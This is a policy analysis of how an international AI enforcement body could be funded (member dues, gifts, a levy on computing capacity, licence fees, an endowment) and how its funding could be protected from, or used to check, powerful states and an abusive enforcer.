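A levy on AI computing capacity would cost the industry relatively little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures all chips against Nvidia's H100. Raising $500 million a year would require a levy of about $29 a year per unit, whereas a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The total would be about 0.05 per cent of the industry's capital spending, which Epoch AI says is approaching $1 trillion a year.

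Faivre and Cen (2026) make a general case for such taxes in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, writing mainly about national governments. They argue that a tax on the AI sector would give regulators a steadier income than yearly appropriations, which change with political priorities. They also list ways such a tax could fail, and most of these would be worse for a world body.

One difficulty with a levy on chips is that it would divide the bill unevenly. On the UN scale, the United States would pay $110 million of the $500 million and China about $100 million. Under a levy based on where chips are, the United States would pay $360 million and China $50 million. If the levy were based on who owns the chips, China would pay even less, since Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips.

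Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. On average each would pay about $71 million, and the reserve could cover the loss of one of them for 21 months, so a single company would have only modest influence over the enforcer. But the US government could forbid all five to pay. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) notes that a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and legal authority over them, while other countries have to rent.

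#### The shipping levy

The closest precedent is a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions that members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) have been negotiating. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick 2026) explains that ships using fuel above a set level of emissions would pay into an IMO fund. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and compensate poorer countries for higher shipping costs.

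In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the plan. Sixty-three delegations endorsed it anyway. That October, after the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions, governments voted for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. On 4 December 2026 they postponed it again, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) says that the scheme cannot now start before 2029. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries supported the scheme's basic design, including the fund, and that a handful held it up.

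Zaritsky and Patrick think the United States objects less to taxing shipping than to a tax that its Treasury neither collects nor spends, and they quote President Trump's promise that there will be "no global taxes" while he is in office. The cost to Americans, which they cite as about $15 a person per year by 2030, does not explain the opposition very well. The United States also wanted the rules to favour liquefied natural gas as a fuel, which it exports more of than any other country, and Saudi Arabia had its own reasons to resist a charge on oil.

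An AI levy would probably meet the same objection in a stronger form, since nearly three-quarters of the money would come from the United States. Washington would be likely to block the treaty if companies paid the enforcer directly. It might agree if the American Treasury collected the money and passed it on, but it could then stop the transfers whenever it liked. This is an inference from the shipping talks, and a future administration might see an AI enforcer differently.

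#### What to charge for

The enforcer would also have to measure what it taxed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering among the tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Until it does, a levy would have to rely on sales records, customs data and companies' own reports.

These records have large gaps. Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for China's computing as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about the rest. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At $29 each, the median would mean losing about $19 million a year in levies. Customs data don't resolve this uncertainty, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia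 recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, which Epoch AI says American export controls generally allow. A levy based on location would charge the host country's data centres for that work, and the Chinese companies would pay only if the data centres raised their prices.

Faivre and Cen show how the choice of what to tax creates further gaps. A charge on rented computing power would miss the computing that companies do in their own data centres, which includes much of what the five largest owners do. A charge per unit of computing, whoever uses it, would close that gap. A charge only on models above a certain size would encourage companies to keep their models just below that size. Companies could also move their data centres to a country outside the treaty, and the enforcer would then lose both the income from that computing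 and the ability to monitor it. Faivre and Cen also expect AI companies to lobby for exemptions, since these companies have far more money and expertise than the people the tax is supposed to benefit.

#### When the enforcer orders a halt

The levy's effect on the enforcer's incentives depends on the same choice. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the enforcer charged a fixed amount per unit of computing power sold and collected $500 million in one year, it could expect about $1.25 billion the next. An order holding sales at the first year's level would cost it about $750 million of that, and a ban on new chips would leave it with no revenue from the levy.

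A charge on chips already in use would be safer, because a ban on new chips would leave the income intact until the old ones wore out. A charge on the largest training runs would be the most dangerous, because a halt to such training would end the enforcer's income just when it most needed inspectors. Faivre and Cen suggest this kind of tax base to fund oversight, because large training runs create much of the need for it.

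Members could remove much of the conflict by fixing the budget and letting the rate float. The enforcer would set the rate by dividing $500 million by the number of units in use, so it would gain nothing from growth. If its limits took half of the world's chips out of service, the rate would rise from $29 to $58, which owners could still afford. The coal and steel levy worked partly this way, because the High Authority could raise the rate up to a ceiling when output fell. A floating rate could make up for any shutdown short of nearly all AI computing, but it would not help if a government blocked collection.

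### Audit and licence fees

To cover the whole illustrative budget, each of the 45 companies that Curl counts would have to pay about $11 million a year, not the $200,000 he suggests. That seems affordable for companies that can build leading models. Such fees also have national precedents, such as the fees on tobacco companies that Faivre and Cen mention, which help pay for American tobacco regulation.

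A company that needed a licence to train large models would have to stop training them if it stopped paying. If all companies paid equal fees, one company's refusal would cost the enforcer only 2.2 per cent of its income, so a company under investigation would have little financial influence over its inspectors. But governments would have to require the licences, and a government that wanted to protect its companies could suspend the requirement, which would stop all their fees at once. Charging larger companies more would be fairer, but it would make the enforcer depend more on the few biggest.

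Strict limits could also leave few companies to charge. If only ten still held licences, each would have to pay $50 million, or the enforcer would have to shrink. It could reasonably shrink somewhat, because it would have fewer companies to inspect, but it would still have to look for secret projects, whose owners would pay no fees.

Fees also tempt an enforcer to inspect too much. An enforcer that charges for each audit earns more by ordering more audits, and one that keeps the fines it imposes earns more by finding violations. A flat yearly fee would remove the reason for needless audits, and members could send any fines to an unrelated fund.

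### An endowment paid in advance

If the enforcer spent 4 per cent of its endowment each year, it would need an endowment of $12.5 billion to produce $500 million a year. On the UN scale, the American share of the endowment would be $2.75 billion. This is a lot to ask of a government for a new body, though the whole endowment would be only a little over 1 per cent of what the AI industry invests in a year. Curl cites the US Federal Reserve as an extraordinary example of a public body funded by interest on its own assets.

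Once the founders had paid into the endowment, a state under investigation could not stop the income by withholding contributions. It might still be able to freeze any assets held under its jurisdiction. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A treaty could give the endowment legal immunity and spread it among several countries, but a country with a large financial centre would keep some power over the assets held there.

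The endowment's investments would also matter. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by the American senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. Founders of an enforcer might like this approach because it would need little cash, but an enforcer that owned AI shares would lose money whenever it restricted AI. If half of the $12.5 billion were in such shares and a halt cut their price by 40 per cent, the endowment would lose $2.5 billion. At a 4 per cent draw, its yearly income would fall from $500 million to $400 million. Even an ordinary fund of large American companies would carry some of this risk. Government bonds would avoid most of it, but they would make the enforcer a creditor of states it inspects.

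Inflation is a slower problem. If the enforcer spent a fixed $500 million a year and prices rose by 3 per cent a year, its budget would buy about a quarter less after ten years. Its workload might also grow much faster than prices. If it ran short, it would have to ask members for more money, and the large payers would regain the influence they had lost to the endowment.

An endowment's greatest weakness is that members could not easily take the money back. Even if the investments earned nothing, $12.5 billion would fund the enforcer for 25 years.

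### How the designs compare

Curl, Daugirdas, and Faivre and Cen do not rate the five designs against these tests, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from the arithmetic above and from what has happened to existing bodies.

| Design | The largest payer stops | A payer under investigation threatens to stop | Limits shrink AI activity | Members want to stop an abusive enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
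| Capped dues | Serious, but the reserve lasts for a year or more | A real threat, though an unlawful one | Almost no effect | They can refuse the next budget |
| Gifts | Depends on the donor's share | A strong and lawful threat | Company gifts may dry up | Most can leave, but one loyal donor can keep it alive |
| Levy on computing | Severe if the United States blocks collection | Weak from one company, strong from its government | Severe for a levy on training, mild with a floating rate on chips in use | Hard if companies pay the enforcer directly |
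| Audit and licence fees | Minor for one company, severe if its government ends licensing | Weak from one company, strong from its government | Income falls, and so do some costs | Hard, and fees for each audit reward excess |
| Endowment | No effect once the founders have paid | No effect, unless the payer can freeze the assets | No effect, unless it holds AI shares | Very hard unless the treaty lets members freeze it |

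Capped dues seem the best way to fund an enforcer, because it could withstand the loss of one unhappy payer but not a general loss of confidence. With the illustrative reserve, it could survive for 13.6 months without its largest contributor but only three months without any of them. Under the levy, it could survive for only 4.2 months without the United States, almost as short a time as without all its contributors. An endowment would keep it running whether one contributor stopped paying or all of them did.

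Mixing sources could improve on this, but only if the same government does not control both. Suppose dues supplied $400 million and flat licence fees $100 million. If the largest state withheld its 22 per cent of the dues, the gap would be $88 million and the reserve would last for 17 months. But if that state's companies supplied 70 per cent of the fees and it also stopped them from paying, the gap would rise to $158 million and the reserve would last for 9.5 months, which is worse than with dues alone.

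### Safeguards and how they could fail

#### Limits on donors

Daugirdas's rules for gifts, three of which Curl adopts, would cap any one donor's share, require a minimum number of donors and restrict the conditions donors may attach.

A cap works only if the organisation is willing to turn money away. If other donors give $200 million and one offers $300 million, a 25 per cent cap lets the enforcer accept only $66.7 million from that donor, a quarter of the resulting $266.7 million total. The enforcer would have to give up $233 million, nearly half of the $500 million offered, and its director would be under great pressure to make an exception. Donors could also avoid a cap by giving through related bodies. For an AI enforcer, the cap would need to count companies from the same country together. Otherwise, five American companies could each give 15 per cent, and three-quarters of the income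 would come from companies that one government could influence.

A rule requiring a minimum number of donors is easier to satisfy without reducing the largest donor's influence. Nine governments could give $1 million each while a tenth gave $91 million. The rule would help only if combined with a cap on each donor's share.

A list of forbidden conditions would give staff a rule to point to when a donor wanted, for example, to choose which laboratories the inspectors visited. Daugirdas worries that donors would then make the same demands in conversation instead of in the contract. She also cites research on how exceptions become normal in large organisations, where officials debate the first exception as a serious risk but stop noticing after several more. Organisations compete for gifts, so one with strict rules may lose money to one with loose rules, although she thinks competition could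 also push them to raise their standards.

Somebody therefore has to enforce the rules. Daugirdas suggests specifying which officials must approve a gift or an exception, and publicly disclosing the conditions and the number of donors. She doubts that telling only member states would lead to action. She describes the World Bank's loan rules as a model. The Bank backs them with random audits and an independent body that hears complaints from people harmed by a breach. Even perfect enforcement would not stop a donor from leaving, because rules on conditions limit what a donor may demand while it pays, and an investigated donor can decide not to pay again.

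#### Longer budgets and penalties for arrears

Members could agree on dues for five years at a time, so that a dispute in the second year would not reopen the whole budget. But many legislatures approve spending each year, and a promise by one government may not bind the next. For example, Faivre and Cen report that the American government's AI testing centre was due up to $10 million in 2026, through an appropriation that Congress has to renew. A five-year budget would also concentrate pressure from payers in the year of renewal, and a payer that expected an unwelcome report could try to delay the report until then.

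Penalties for arrears could start much earlier than the two-year limit in the UN Charter. They could also apply without a vote, so that members could not avoid a confrontation as they did in 1965. Interest would remove the advantage of paying late. At 5 per cent a quarter, the maximum surcharge in the coal and steel community, a state that paid $110 million one year late would owe another $22 million. The enforcer could also suspend services. Curl notes that the UN's telecommunications agency pauses technical help to members that do not pay.

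Such penalties work best on states that need something from the organisation. A large AI power might need little from the enforcer, and if it refused to pay its dues, it would probably refuse to pay interest on them. The treaty should also not penalise states in arrears by withdrawing inspections, because a government that wanted to get rid of the inspectors would then only have to stop paying.

#### Separating money from decisions

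CERN gives each member one vote, however much it contributes. An AI enforcer could do the same, so that a large contributor could not outvote the others on whether it had broken the rules. Large contributors could still use their money to gain influence. At the UN, those without extra votes have withheld dues or earmarked their funding.

The removal of the Saudi-led coalition from the UN's 2016 list suggests a different separation, which might matter more. The officials who judge violations could take no part in raising money and answer to no one who does. At an AI enforcer, a panel of inspectors with fixed terms could publish its findings without the director's approval. The director could still leave the panel short of staff, so it would need its own budget line. This proposal is an inference from Daugirdas's concern about work that judges states, not one of her rules.

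### Stopping an enforcer that abuses its power

An AI enforcer would have unusual opportunities to do harm. Its inspectors might see companies' most valuable secrets and pass them to a rival. It might inspect one country's laboratories far more strictly than another's, or use its power over computing to demand things that are not in the treaty. A director could present each of these actions as necessary for safety, and outsiders who couldn't see the evidence would find that hard to dispute.

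Control of money is one of the oldest checks on officials who behave like this. It requires neither their cooperation nor proof of misconduct in court. Zaritsky and Patrick describe the shipping fund as money "that no member freely appropriated", and that phrase contains a fair objection to the plan as well as an obstacle. A legislature that never votes on the money never has a chance to refuse it. Opponents of an endowment or an automatic levy could reasonably say that an enforcer funded this way would answer to nobody.

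The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress every year. Lenders argued in court that this removed a check the constitution requires, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in May 2024 by seven votes to two. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, chosen by President Trump, declined to draw the next instalment. The bureau's secure income had protected it from Congress but not from the president, who could appoint its head. For a world enforcer, too, the power to choose and remove the director may matter as much as the power to cut the budget.

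If individual payers can check the enforcer by withholding money, they can do so for any reason. A state could cut off funds because inspectors have leaked secrets, but it could do the same to bury a finding against it. This check also works only for rich states. If the enforcer mistreated a state that paid 0.1 per cent of the dues, that state could withhold only $500,000 a year, and the reserve would cover the loss for 250 years.

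#### A collective vote to suspend the money

Members could instead hold the power to suspend funds collectively. An accused state could not use it alone, and a poor state's vote would count as much as a rich one's. The strength of the check would depend on the voting rule, as it did in the two votes on Bustani. In a body with 90 members, suspending funds would take 60 votes if the rule required two-thirds of all members. If it required two-thirds of the votes for and against, and 40 members abstained, 34 votes would be enough.

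A suspension would also have to cover the reserve and every source of income, or the enforcer could keep operating for three months on its reserve and for longer on its fees. Members might exempt a small sum for guarding confidential files and keeping monitoring equipment running, because a vote to stop the abuse could otherwise leave those files exposed.

This check fails when the majority approves of the abuse. If 70 of the 90 members were content to let the enforcer cripple one country's AI industry, that country could never win a vote, and withholding its dues might be its only peaceful means of resistance. This is the strongest argument for leaving payers some power to act alone. A court that could quickly suspend a particular order would be a better protection, because it could do so without stopping the enforcer's other work. The court would need judges whom the majority could not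 replace at will.

#### Expiry dates

Members could also set an end date for the enforcer's funding or its whole mandate, so that its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it going. If there are 90 members and all vote, suspending the enforcer under a two-thirds rule takes 60 votes. Ending it by refusing renewal takes 31 no votes if renewal needs two-thirds, or 45 if renewal needs a simple majority.

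An expiry date can let a powerful state shut down a body that investigates it or its allies. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, repeatedly vetoed an extension that autumn, and the team closed in November. The OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, gave similar work to its staff in 2018. An AI enforcer with an expiry date would need a renewal vote that no state could veto, and probably a rule that investigations already under way would continue.

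#### Outside audit

Auditors are less dangerous to an honest enforcer because they cannot shut it down. They can tell members whether officials have misused money and, if their mandate is wide enough, whether inspections have followed the rules. An ordinary financial audit would miss most of the abuses that matter here, such as passing secrets to a favoured government, because they need not appear in the accounts.

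Auditors would therefore need access to inspection files, which companies and governments would be reluctant to allow. They would also need to be independent of the enforcer and its largest payers. A small fixed charge on the budget, outside the director's control, could pay for them. Members could also require a vote on suspension within a month of a serious audit finding, though they could still vote to do nothing.

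#### What a stop would do

The effects of cutting the enforcer's funding would depend on how its limits worked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys proposals, some of which build licences into the chips themselves. If chips stopped working when their licences ran out, and only the enforcer could renew them, licensed computing would halt once the enforcer could no longer pay its staff. Members would therefore hesitate to defund it, however badly it behaved. If companies were instead free to train models unless an inspector objected, a loss of funding would remove the limits, and a company that wanted to escape them would have a strong reason to encourage members to suspend funding.

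This is an inference from the design of the licences, and none of the works on funding discusses it. It suggests a treaty should specify what happens to existing limits when the money stops. For example, national regulators could take over renewing licences for a fixed period while the members decided whether to repair the enforcer or close it. Countries without a capable regulator would need help to do this, and each regulator would be under its own government's control.
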